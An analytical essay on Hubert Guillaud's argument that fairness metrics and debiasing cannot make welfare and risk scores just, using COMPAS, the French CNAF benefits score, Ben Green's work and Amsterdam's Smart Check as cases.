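# Hubert Guillaud's critique of technical fixes for algorithmic bias

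## Hubert Guillaud, scoring systems and the case for correcting their bias

Hubert Guillaud is a French journalist who writes about what computing does to public services, work and inequality. He edits the site *Dans les algorithmes* (Inside the algorithms). Before that he was for many years editor-in-chief of InternetActu.net, an online magazine about digital technology, and an expert at the Fing, a French non-profit that studied the uses of the internet. His criticism of technology is also openly a criticism of capitalism. Asked in Souveraine Tech's *Tous les rouages du numérique, du sol au plafond* (2022) what the world was chasing with all its new tools, he answered "money, always", and added that digital technology spreads only because it allows new economies of scale. In *IA : un conflit de classe*, Guillaud (2026) admits that his reading of the world is sometimes "a bit binary", then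 describes attitudes to AI as increasingly a matter of class, with supporters coming almost entirely from the highest occupational groups.

In 2025 the Paris publisher La Fabrique brought out Hubert Guillaud's book *Les algorithmes contre la société* (Algorithms against society). Guillaud argues that statistical tests and technical repairs cannot by themselves make scoring systems just, because much of the harm lies in what the scores are for. A score here is a number that an institution computes from a person's data and uses to rank, select or refuse that person. Guillaud had already written about the subject in February 2018 in "L'austérité est un algorithme" (Austerity is an algorithm), an InternetActu article that ANAS, the French association of social workers, cites in a text on rule by algorithm. The introduction to Berthier's (2021) interview with him covers school placement, welfare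 benefits and work on digital platforms. In France, much of the criticism has focused on family benefits, where the national fund, CNAF, and its local offices, the CAF, score claimants to choose whom to inspect.

Most people who disagree with Guillaud accept that scores can discriminate. They think engineers can find and correct the discrimination, and that this is easier with a score than with a human official. They base their case on some statistics and on how institutions build scores.

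### How a score is made

An institution first chooses the outcome it wants the score to predict, called the target variable, such as loan default for a bank or overpayment for a benefits office. It then gathers past cases with known outcomes, along with other details it recorded about the people involved, such as income, address or family situation. A program searches for the weights on those details that best reproduce the known outcomes. In the simplest versions, it multiplies each detail by its weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. In *Algorithme discriminatoire de la CAF*, a written question in the French National Assembly, Lepvraud describes the CAF score this way, with weights from −0.81 to +0.89.

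An institution that scores people between 0 and 1 has to set a threshold, say 0.7, above which it acts. The threshold may depend on things that have little to do with prediction, like how many inspectors an office employs. The institution also has to choose what action to take. An office that can predict overpayments could send an inspector, or it could ring the claimant and help to fix the form. A score's purpose is what the institution uses it to do, and two offices with the same target variable can have quite different purposes.

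Bias comes mostly from past records. Perelmuter (2020), in *Algorithmes : contrôle des biais S.V.P*, a report for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, gives the example of a recruitment system that learns from the people who currently hold a job. If 90% of them are men, the program may rate women as unsuited to the work and recommend fewer of them. Deleting sex from the records works poorly because other details reveal it, just as a postcode can indicate race or poverty. Saporta (2022), in *Fairness, explainability, paradoxes and bias*, suggests the name "ostrich bias" for the belief that a score is fair as long as the sensitive detail is left out of the data.

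The records are also incomplete. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it trains its next score on the people it accepted. The problem is worse for employers, who can hardly ever observe whether a candidate would have done the job well. In that situation, Saporta writes, the algorithm merely automates the earlier process.

### Fairness metrics and the COMPAS dispute

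Researchers check whether a score discriminates by using fairness metrics, statistical tests that compare how a system treats different groups. Saporta cites one survey that counted more than twenty of these metrics and an IBM toolkit that offers 71. Most of the controversy involves only demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity. In the formulas below, A is the group a person belongs to and Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 if the person defaults or reoffends. D is the decision, with D = 1 if the institution refuses or flags the person. The vertical bar means "given that".

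Demographic parity requires the same rate of refusal in every group:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = a′)

Under demographic parity, if 30% of men who apply for a mortgage get one, about 30% of women who apply should get one too. Pégny (2023), in *État de l'art : l'équité algorithmique*, connects this idea to the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, under which a protected group's hiring rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. A shortfall is evidence of discrimination but does not prove it. The metric is easy to check because an auditor needs to know only who applied and who got what, but it doesn't measure what happened before people applied. In Pégny's example, 60 men and 3 women apply for building jobs, and the firm hires a third of each group, which gives it 20 men and one woman. The metric also doesn't use the outcome Y, so a bank could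 satisfy it by choosing its male borrowers carefully and its female borrowers at random.

Equal error rates, which the technical literature calls equalized odds, bring the outcome in:

P(D = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = a′, Y = 0)

P(D = 0 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(D = 0 | A = a′, Y = 1)

The upper line sets false positive rates equal, so among people who would have repaid, the bank must refuse the same share in each group. The lower line does the same for false negative rates, so among people who will default, the bank must accept the same share in each group.

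Predictive parity turns the condition round and starts from the decision:

P(Y = 1 | A = a, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | A = a′, D = 1)

Of the people the score flags, the same share in every group should turn out to have the predicted outcome. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV. A stricter version of this criterion also requires accepted applicants to repay at the same rate in each group.

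Equal error rates and predictive parity are different measures, and they matter to different people. Someone who would have repaid a loan cares about the chance of being wrongly refused, which is an error rate, while the official reading the file wants to know how likely a flag is to be correct, which is a predictive value.

COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, made the difference famous. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an audit of it. According to Saporta, ProPublica found that among defendants who had not been re-arrested, Black defendants were twice as likely to have been wrongly labelled high-risk, and it concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. The company that made COMPAS replied that the tool did not discriminate, because roughly the same proportion of high-risk defendants were later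 re-arrested, whatever their race. Both sets of figures were correct, but ProPublica had tested for equal false positive rates and the company for predictive parity.

They could both be right because of base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, and where it differs between groups, a simple identity ties the metrics together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

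Here FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the score flags. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom it doesn't flag. PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and p is the base rate, the share of all people who have it. The identity follows from counting, however the score works. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people by mistake. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the FPR.

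Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a score has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| People the score flags | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Mistaken flags | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same proportion of cases in each. Yet an innocent member of Group 1 is four times as likely to be flagged by mistake as an innocent member of Group 2. The score also fails demographic parity, since it flags half of Group 1 and a fifth of Group 2.

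Suppose a regulator requires equal false positive rates. To bring Group 1's rate down to 5%, the score can flag only 25 of its members by mistake. If 80% of flags must still be correct, the score can correctly flag only 100 people in Group 1, and it misses 400 of the 500 it was meant to find. The regulator could instead let Group 2's rate rise to 20%. The score would still flag 160 people in Group 2 correctly, but it would also flag 160 by mistake, so only half of its flags there would be correct. This would harm 120 more people in Group 2 without helping anyone in Group 1.

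The conflict disappears only in narrow cases, such as when the groups have the same base rate or the score never flags anyone by mistake. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which errors matter most, and Saporta regards this as an ethical question that statistics cannot settle. The metrics are still useful. Pégny takes a pluralist position, in which each metric suits some contexts but none is the definition of fairness. COMPAS, for example, treated men and women separately. The argument for doing so was that women reoffend less and should therefore get parole more often, which strict demographic parity would rule out.

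The calculations depend on recorded base rates, which may be wrong. COMPAS predicts re-arrest, and arrest records partly reflect where the police look. If officers arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded base rate is too high, which distorts the predictive values and error rates. A score could then pass a test of predictive parity because it predicts arrests equally well for each group, even if some of those arrests would not have been made had the person belonged to another group.

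### Where debiasing can act

Debiasing means changing the data, the training or the decision threshold so that a system meets a fairness metric.

The standard way to correct biased data is to change how much each record counts. If women make up half of the population but a fifth of the records, an engineer can give each woman's record a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each man's a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the program then learns as though the sample were balanced. Saporta considers this generally effective when each person's chance of entering the records is known and above zero. It cannot account for people who had no chance of entering them, which is the bank's problem with refused applicants. It also does little when the records accurately reflect an unequal society. If employers pay women less, even the best algorithm will predict lower wages for women. To get a different prediction,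 an engineer has to change the data so that they no longer match what happened, which requires a judgment about what should have happened.

Training offers another opening. A program normally looks for the weights that give the smallest prediction error. The engineer can have it minimise a sum instead:

prediction error + λ × (gap between groups on the chosen metric)

At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the program allows more error to make the gap smaller. According to Institut Montaigne's 2020 report, correcting an algorithm to make it fair often lowers its performance, because any added constraint limits how far developers can optimise for the original criterion. The working group expected many organisations to find the work difficult and costly.

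The last place an engineer can act is the threshold, by leaving the score unchanged and setting a different cut-off for each group. In the example above, a higher threshold for Group 1 would reduce its mistaken flags but also miss more of the people the score is meant to identify. This is the easiest repair to make and probably the hardest to defend in public, because two people with identical scores can get different decisions. Institut Montaigne acknowledged the general difficulty, writing that complete fairness between individuals and complete fairness between groups are mathematically incompatible.

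Separate thresholds also require the institution to know which group each person belongs to. That is a serious obstacle in France, which has long preferred to recognise citizens as equal in rights and not to count them by origin. Institut Montaigne wanted to loosen this for algorithms through what it called active fairness. Organisations could collect protected characteristics, but only to test for bias, only from a sample of users, and only after declaring an impact assessment to the CNIL, the data protection authority. A benefits office could then discover that its score makes more mistakes about people of foreign origin, but it could not give them a separate threshold because it would not know which of its users they were. It would have to change the data or the training instead.

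### The case for correction

None of this troubles the defenders of correction much, because they are comparing the score with the person who would otherwise decide. The identity above applies to human decisions too. A loan officer who refuses people from groups with different base rates faces the same conflict between error rates and predictive values, but nobody records the officer's false positive rate.

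Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, who work in economics, computer science and law, made the best-known version of this argument. They argue that preventing discrimination requires detecting it, which can be extremely hard when humans make the decisions. Algorithms may increase the risk of discrimination, but they can also make it easier to detect and therefore to stop. *L'équité dans la machine* (Benbouzid, 2022), a sociological study of fairness research, summarises this argument and reports that most researchers in the field share the idea.

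A score should be easier to examine than a caseworker's judgement. Suppose an auditor suspects a caseworker of being harsher on claimants with foreign names. The auditor has to collect years of files, allow for every other difference between them, and guess at what the caseworker noticed, which even the caseworker may not know. With a score, the auditor can submit the same file twice with a single detail changed, and repeat this for ten thousand files in an afternoon. If a gap appears, an engineer can alter the threshold or retrain the system, and the change reaches every local office at once. Retraining a few thousand caseworkers is slower, and nobody can be sure that it has worked. On this view, an institution that abandons its score and returns to human judgement may discriminate as much as before while leaving less evidence of it.

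That seems right, but it depends on access. An auditor can run ten thousand files through the system only if the institution allows it, or if enough of the system's behaviour is visible from outside. A secret score is about as hard to inspect as the caseworker's mind, and it is applied to many more people.

Institut Montaigne made the case for correcting algorithmic bias in France in March 2020. Its working group had co-chairs from the Abeona foundation and the consulting firm Capgemini, and its members included staff of Microsoft, IBM, Uber and AXA alongside academics such as the sociologist Dominique Cardon. They argued that people often make biased judgements without realising it and are inconsistent from one decision to the next, whereas an organisation that uses an algorithm has to set rules that apply to everybody and can then measure the results to check for bias. They thought that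 restricting algorithms on mere suspicion would deprive France of tools that make decisions more objective and leave it under American and Chinese technological domination. They recommended against a general law on algorithmic bias and against systematic state control. But for algorithms that can deny people essential services, endanger their safety or limit their fundamental rights, they wanted transparency about the data and the objectives set for the system, a right to appeal, and a public capacity to audit.

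Some of what the working group wrote in 2020 is now out of date. It said that there were few public examples of algorithmic bias in France or continental Europe, and that the proven ones involved American companies. In November 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published its report on the CAF score and accused a French public body of discriminating against the poorest claimants.

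The defenders also recognise that their subject is political. Benbouzid traces fairness research to work on privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Latanya Sweeney, and describes a field in which "bias" has long meant more than a deviation from the truth. If the society that produces the data is unjust, a perfectly accurate model reproduces the injustice, so researchers have to define what is just before they can measure departures from it. Benbouzid concludes that greater methodological rigour will never eliminate bias altogether. The much more business-minded Institut Montaigne likewise wrote that fairness would always involve political choices.

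Its central proposal was to test algorithms for bias as drug companies test medicines for side effects. Doctors can safely prescribe a drug without fully understanding how it works if it has been properly tested, and the working group thought the same should be true of using a complicated score. The analogy works well for bias. But a drug trial also has to show that the drug helps the patient, and even a fairly calibrated score might not help the claimant it sends to an inspector.

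## Guillaud's argument that the harm lies in what a score is for

Guillaud's objection starts with the claimants who are inspected because of their score. In Berthier's *Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible ?* (2021), an interview for the magazine *Agir par la culture*, he asked why France builds systems to check people's benefits to the last cent rather than to help them claim what they are entitled to. He cited an estimate by the charity Secours catholique that on average 30% of benefits go unclaimed. He also put benefit fraud at €1 billion to €10 billion and tax fraud at €100 billion or more, and complained that the state builds systems to hunt for benefit fraud but not for tax evasion.

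That last claim is overstated, because the French tax authority has used data mining to choose whom to audit since the mid-2010s. But the question about unclaimed benefits is a good one, and much of Guillaud's argument follows from it.

### How the argument runs

Guillaud has been making versions of the argument since at least 2018, when he published "L'austérité est un algorithme". *Résister à l'algocratie* (Magos, 2020), a booklet for people who work with families, cites that article for cases of automated debt recovery in Australia and Michigan. In 2016 the Australian welfare agency Centrelink automated its comparison of people's benefits with the income they had declared for tax. Claimants got threatening emails and automatic phone calls, and found it hard or impossible to contest the debt. Bias between groups isn't needed to explain what went wrong, and the agency would have satisfied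 demographic parity if it had harassed every group at the same rate.

Guillaud's later statements, put together, give roughly this argument:

- Predictions come from records of the past and tend to repeat it.
- To score people is to sort them into the deserving and the undeserving.
- The institution chooses the purpose of the sorting.
- Correcting the sorting leaves that purpose intact.
- So correction cannot by itself make the score just.

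In 2021 Guillaud called this kind of calculation deeply conservative because it is rooted in old data, when people need to reinterpret the past to change the future. The French benefits score is a good example. According to CAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the version in use until the end of 2025 was trained on records from October 2015 to March 2017, although the government had since reformed both housing aid and the main benefit for low-paid workers. But the conclusion that the harm lies in what a score is for doesn't really depend on the data being old, because a score trained on perfect and current records would serve the same purpose.

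Guillaud states only part of the claim about sorting. He told Berthier that he was worried about systems that rank students by "merit" (the quotation marks are his) and about a society that manages its poor so efficiently that it no longer needs to end poverty. A year later, in a passage about the researcher Kate Crawford, he told Souveraine Tech that calculations serve to discriminate and to amplify hierarchies. One can infer from these remarks that a benefits score divides claimants into the deserving and the undeserving. The inference seems fair when a high score brings suspicion, but it would not apply to a hospital that ranks patients by urgency, since nobody thinks less of a patient for being at the top of the list.

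Guillaud said in 2022 that calculations "have objectives, but are not objective". In the 2021 interview, he said that governments automate welfare above all to reduce the number of people who receive it. He thinks officials usually mean cutting costs when they talk about efficiency. He would judge a welfare service by its generosity and by how many people it reaches, not by the overpayments it recovers.

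Guillaud's clearest example of a correction that misses the point is school placement. Officials can keep refining how they rank pupils, such as by comparing each pupil's average with the class average to judge the pupil's level more accurately. Guillaud feared that pursuing justice through calculation would not produce it, and that political reform would be reduced to changing the formula. He made a similar point about facial recognition and predictive policing, which do not include civil liberties among their parameters, however refined and fair the systems may be. Extending his argument to fairness metrics and benefit scores requires a small further inference.

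The argument also needs a premise missing from the list, that the purpose does harm. If inspections were good for claimants, or at least reasonable to ask of them, choosing fairly whom to inspect might be all that justice required. Whether Guillaud is right about the French score therefore depends a good deal on what CNAF does with it.

### What the CNAF score predicts

CNAF calculates a score every month for every household registered with it, and 13.8 million households receive its benefits. They include 32.3 million people, 13.5 million of them children, according to a court application that challenges the score and that ANAS has published. Inspectors in the local offices get a list of files ranked from highest to lowest risk. They may depart from it, for example to plan a sensible route for home visits.

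In 2024 the score led to 166,000 inspections. That was less than 1% of CNAF's checks, because most are automatic comparisons with data from other agencies. But the score led to 46% of the inspections that officers made in person, which are by far the most intrusive.

The target variable is an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasts at least six months, not fraud, which requires intent. CNAF says openly that nearly all its checks look for mistakes. Only 7% of the inspections triggered by the score in 2024, or about 11,600 cases, ended in a finding of fraud.

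Ministers and managers talk about fraud, but the score predicts mistakes. La Quadrature du Net's *Family Branch of the French Welfare System* (2022) gives a financial reason for this. Mistakes are more common than fraud, and an office can recover the money without proving that anyone meant to cheat, so each inspection brings in more. The group also quotes a former head of fraud control at CNAF, who wrote in 2006 that overpayments come from the complexity of the benefits, especially those for people in precarious situations. Anyone who knew this could have predicted, before the score was used, that it would pick out people in those situations.

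The early versions support this. La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code for the versions CNAF used between 2010 and 2018. According to its *CAF*, a claimant's score rose with a low income, unemployment, minimum benefits, a high rent relative to income or a home in a poor neighbourhood. Working while receiving the disability allowance was among the factors that raised it most.

In January 2026 CNAF replaced the model. It removed sex, nationality and address, along with past inspections and behaviour such as how often a claimant phones or logs in to the website. It trained the new version on 12,000 randomly selected files that inspectors had checked, so the program didn't learn only from people the offices already suspected. These careful changes address several of the complaints about bias. CNAF also considered other target variables but kept the existing one.

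That decision strongly affects who ends up at the top of the list. Once prefilled income declarations are in use, a household that receives more than €1,400 a month in benefits has 2.9 times the odds of being in the target group of an otherwise identical household that receives less than €200. If the household receiving less has a 10% chance of a large overpayment, the one receiving more has a chance of about 24%. CAF explains that this is partly because an error is more likely to reach €600 when the benefits are larger. An office that defined a serious error as a percentage of a household's benefits would get a different list from the same files.

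Some of the other weights are just as revealing:

| Characteristic of the household | Effect on the odds, with prefilled declarations |
|---|---|
| A child over 19 at home | × 2.1 |
| A partner without work | × 1.3 |
| Both partners in work | × 0.8 |
| A professional guardian manages the file | × 0.3 |

CNAF attributes the low risk among claimants under guardianship to the help they get with their declarations. People with guardians may also lead more stable lives, so the figure doesn't prove that help prevents errors. But it suggests that CNAF could treat a high score as a sign that a claimant needs help with a form.

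CNAF replies to the charge that it looks only for money it can take back by saying that its inspectors correct errors in both directions. All its checks in 2024 corrected €1.68 billion, of which about €1.26 billion was overpayments and €420 million was arrears it owed to claimants. CNAF also estimates that 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, compared with only 10% of arrears. If most arrears get corrected anyway, using a score to look for them would uncover less than using one to look for overpayments.

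This argument makes the choice of target look less cynical than La Quadrature du Net suggests, but it covers only people who already have a file. Someone who has never applied for a benefit can't turn up in a random sample of claimants. CNAF also uses its data for campaigns that tell people about benefits they may be missing, so Guillaud's picture of a system built only for surveillance is too bleak, although a household with a high risk score still gets an inspector.

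### A thousand inspections

To see what correction would change, suppose an office has 10,000 claimants and enough staff for 1,000 inspections a year. Its score flags lone parents far more often than other claimants, and a regulator tells the office to inspect both groups at the same rate.

| | Lone parents | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Inspections under the original score | 700 (17.5%) | 300 (5%) | 1,000 |
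| Inspections at equal rates | 400 (10%) | 600 (10%) | 1,000 |

Under the original score, a lone parent is 3.5 times as likely as another claimant to be inspected. Inspecting both groups at equal rates removes that difference and spares 300 lone parents an inspection. This matters because inspections can be miserable, and concentrating them on lone parents is unfair.

However, 300 other households now take their place. The office still makes 1,000 inspections, and the inspectors arrive with the same expectations. La Quadrature du Net quotes one claimant who had to explain an internet subscription and what they had bought with €20 in cash. It also quotes a CAF inspector, from research by the sociologist Vincent Dubois, on how colleagues think about a household with a high score: "if I am here, it means there is something there". Equalising the rates doesn't change how inspectors approach these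 households. The office also doesn't look for benefits that claimants are missing. If the state owes money to 500 of the 10,000 households, the office will find some of them by accident and miss the rest.

Now suppose the office goes back to its original score, which selects 700 lone parents and 300 others, but sends each of them an adviser. The adviser corrects the form, makes sure the mistake doesn't continue, and checks whether the household could claim anything else. Lone parents are still 3.5 times as likely to get a visit, and demographic parity fails by exactly as much as before. Yet hardly anyone would want to debias this list, because the people with the most complicated files are getting the most help. The two cases differ only in what the score is for. Guillaud asked for something like this in 2021, when he called for digital technology that is used to help people and not to constrain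 them.

A defender of inspections could say that the example favors the adviser too much. Public money is limited, and the office may have a duty to recover what it overpaid. Finding an overpayment after seven months is also better for the claimant than finding it after two years, when the debt is much larger. Both points are fair, but they concern what the office should do with its 1,000 visits, and the office can't settle that question with a fairness metric.

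### The researchers Guillaud draws on

Guillaud relies on Vincent Dubois for the history of welfare checks, citing his book *Contrôler les assistés* on how public services share more and more data to check up on claimants. Dubois, Paris and Weill (2018) describe how data mining came to CNAF. The technique suited managers who had already begun to see checks as a way to control risk. It centralised decisions about whom to inspect, left local staff with less initiative, and in practice concentrated inspections on people in precarious situations. This supports Guillaud's claim that the institution chooses the score's purpose. It also suggests that the policy and the score reinforced each other, in which case abolishing the score might not change the policy much.

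In 2022 Guillaud cited a finding by the association Changer de Cap that a change in income of as little as €50 or €100 could trigger an automatic check. In three quarters of the cases the association had observed, the check led to the suspension of all the household's benefits, including those not in question. The true proportion may well be lower, because people are more likely to approach an association when something has gone badly wrong. But this harm comes from a rule about suspending payments, and that rule would remain even if the score were perfectly calibrated.

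Guillaud draws on other writers for the broader politics of his argument. He adopts Kate Crawford's idea that AI is an industry of power that rests on bad measurement, and the essayist Evgeny Morozov's suspicion of treating every problem as one that calculation can solve. Like the philosopher Achille Mbembe, he worries about a world in which a change to a calculation can revoke anything at any moment. His example is housing aid, which the state recalculates every three months. People who need €150 or €200 a month to pay the rent mostly need to know that the money will keep coming.

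Guillaud takes a doubt about transparency from *Contre l'alternumérisme*, by Julia Laïnae and Nicolas Alep. He told Berthier that publishing code and data doesn't turn a right-wing technology into a left-wing one, because the problem is what the calculations produce. He still doesn't object to auditing as such, but he wants audits to cover more than the difference between groups. In 2022 he complained to Souveraine Tech that nobody audited the CAF score for its proportionality, purpose, justice or effects.

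### Ben Green's formalism and realism

The most developed theory behind Guillaud's position comes from Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan. MIT Press published Green's *Algorithmic Realism*, a handbook for data scientists, in October 2026. Guillaud (2026) reviewed it at length in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* on the day it came out.

Green calls the usual way of teaching and practising data science "algorithmic formalism". A formalist judges an algorithm by its mathematical properties, such as its accuracy or its score on a fairness metric, and leaves out the society around it. Any resulting guarantee covers how the algorithm behaves, but not how people will use it. Guillaud's review connects this with the political scientist James Scott's work on the state's narrowed field of vision, and with Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's argument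 that formalism tends to strengthen hierarchies. Green proposes "algorithmic realism" instead, which means starting from a problem in the world and judging an algorithm by its effects in practice.

Green came to this view through a failed project. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, he describes trying to help Memphis decide which run-down properties to repair or demolish. His team struggled to get data on the condition of the houses. The web platform it built stopped working soon after the handover because the city had no staff to maintain it. The city didn't have the money to repair or demolish the properties anyway. Making the model more accurate, or fairer between neighbourhoods, would not have solved any of these problems.

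Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, had already applied the same thinking to fairness metrics. He calls the standard approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it resembles formal equality, the principle that similar cases should be treated alike. The approach is weak because it looks only at a single moment of decision. A university that applies the same grade and test score standards to every applicant satisfies formal equality, but if Black and white children have had unequal schooling, the university carries that inequality forward.

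Green argues that the same narrow view produces the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity that came out of the COMPAS dispute. It leaves reformers to choose between an algorithm that is only superficially fair and the status quo without one. Defenders of correction offer much the same choice when they compare the score with a prejudiced official.

Green proposes looking at what happens before and after the decision. He calls this "substantive algorithmic fairness", after a tradition in law and philosophy that looks for social hierarchies and tries to dismantle them. He wants reformers to reduce both the inequalities that feed into the decision and the harm to people it goes against. He doesn't want to turn this into another formula for the program to satisfy. Guillaud's review has a section on the same shift from fairness measures to structural interventions.

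The arithmetic of fairness metrics helps explain why this could work. The metrics conflict less when a policy brings groups' base rates closer together. Making a flag less harmful doesn't change that conflict, but it reduces the harm from errors, since a mistaken flag that leads to a helpful phone call does little damage.

Green is more hopeful about data science than Guillaud is. He has written a manual for people who build algorithms, whereas Guillaud told Berthier that society should decide where computing should not be used at all. But they agree that the most useful reform may be to change something other than the score, and CNAF has recently made such a change. Since March 2025, claimants across France have received income declarations with most figures already filled in, for both the minimum income benefit and the supplement for low-paid workers. CAF expects this to cut overpayments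 and arrears considerably. It has also lengthened the minimum gap between inspections from 12 or 18 months to 24.

In Green's terms, these are changes before and after the decision, and they may do more for claimants than removing a variable from the model. CNAF also expects the prefilled forms to make many of its existing checks unnecessary. It plans to use some of the freed staff time for more inspections chosen using the score.

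## Whether corrected or audited systems have become fairer

Guillaud's objection would be somewhat weaker if audits and debiasing reliably made scores fairer, because the scores would do less damage even if their purpose stayed the same. He accepts that audits are worth having but doubts that they change much.

### What audits have changed

In *Auditer l'IA*, Guillaud (2026) reviews *Auditing AI*, a book of about a hundred pages by eleven authors, most of them computer scientists. They define an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. An auditor can often do this by watching how the system behaves, without seeing its code.

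The allocation of donor kidneys is an early example of an audited system. Doctors and patients have kept checking how kidneys are distributed by age, sex, region and ethnic origin, and have revised the calculation as medical knowledge has changed. Another early example is Sabre, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in the 1960s. Rival airlines noticed that many of their flights were unavailable to book and demanded an audit. American had thought it normal to put its own seats first. Regulators eventually required the method of calculation to be public.

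Their modern example is Facebook. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the company let advertisers exclude users by race. The US Justice Department sued, but didn't settle with Meta, Facebook's owner, until 2022. During those years Facebook kept saying it had solved the problem, but journalists and researchers found new evidence of discrimination whenever they audited its advertising system. Meta paid $115,000, removed the feature that had caused the problem and agreed to regular independent audits.

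The book's authors think these cases show that audits protect fairness and serve democracy. Guillaud concludes from the same cases that audits are difficult and slow, and that the companies they catch barely suffer. He calls the Facebook payment derisory. He still considers audits the least bad tool available, but he worries that they have become the main way of regulating AI everywhere, and that they could become the only way and grow less effective with use.

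The small payment is weak evidence against audits, because it was the largest civil penalty that American fair housing law allowed. Legislators could raise that limit without changing how audits are done. The six years are stronger evidence, because Facebook's engineers could alter the system whenever they liked, and each time the auditors had to start again. Who complains probably matters too. The airlines that objected to Sabre had lawyers and a regulator they could go to, which is more than most benefits claimants have.

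Guillaud made a similar complaint in a 2024 article on automated recruitment, where he argued that firms dismiss proven failures as unrepresentative. For *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms in February 2026. The same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, and generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human ones despite missing obvious information. A vendor could dismiss these results on those grounds, since two platforms are a tiny sample. But an employer can hardly claim to treat candidates consistently with a tool that gives identical CVs different scores.

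An obvious objection to Guillaud is that much of his evidence comes from audits. Without them he would know far less about how scores affect people, because the institutions had often not examined these effects themselves. CNAF confirmed to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, and Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to test whether its welfare score flagged vulnerable groups too often. After Lighthouse Reports published its findings on Rotterdam in 2023, the city suspended the score.

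But routine audits that certify a score differ from outside audits that get one suspended. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) say they think the audits regulators now require, such as New York City's bias audits for some hiring tools, are necessary. They also warn that an auditor who arrives after the institution has chosen its objective may end up certifying an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who sets the goals, who controls the tools, who gains and who can contest the results. Guillaud similarly complained that nobody had audited the purpose of the CAF score.

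### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is a good test of whether debiasing works, because the city badly wanted it to work and let outsiders check. It began designing a score called Smart Check in 2019. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the project.

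When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of their applications.

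The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 for investigation. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

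Amsterdam also chose an interpretable model, meaning one whose workings people can follow. Guillaud has some sympathy for this kind of technical fix. In *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026), he recommends the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's argument that lawmakers could require interpretable models wherever these perform as well as opaque ones. Amsterdam's model was easier for outsiders to scrutinize, but its first version was still biased.

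To test it, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
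| Share of the whole group with a wrong flag | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share with a wrong flag among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The fairness measures conflict here, as they did in the COMPAS dispute. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that the base rates also differed, with about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants counting as worth investigating.

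The city decided to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Under this metric, applicants who had done nothing wrong could still face unequal risks, which they might consider unfair. Suppose the city had brought the share to 14% in both groups. Only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, compared with 53% of the Dutch. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would therefore have a 14/40, or 35%, chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 14/53, or about 26%, for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

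The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. It gave less weight to investigation-worthy applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones, and did the reverse for the other applications. This made the model less likely to associate the characteristics of non-Western applicants with errors. Before the change, the model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western applicants, and afterwards the two rates were nearly the same.

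Other gaps grew. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong became much larger, as one would expect from the base rates. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that disparity also increased. The city hadn't checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned officials that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

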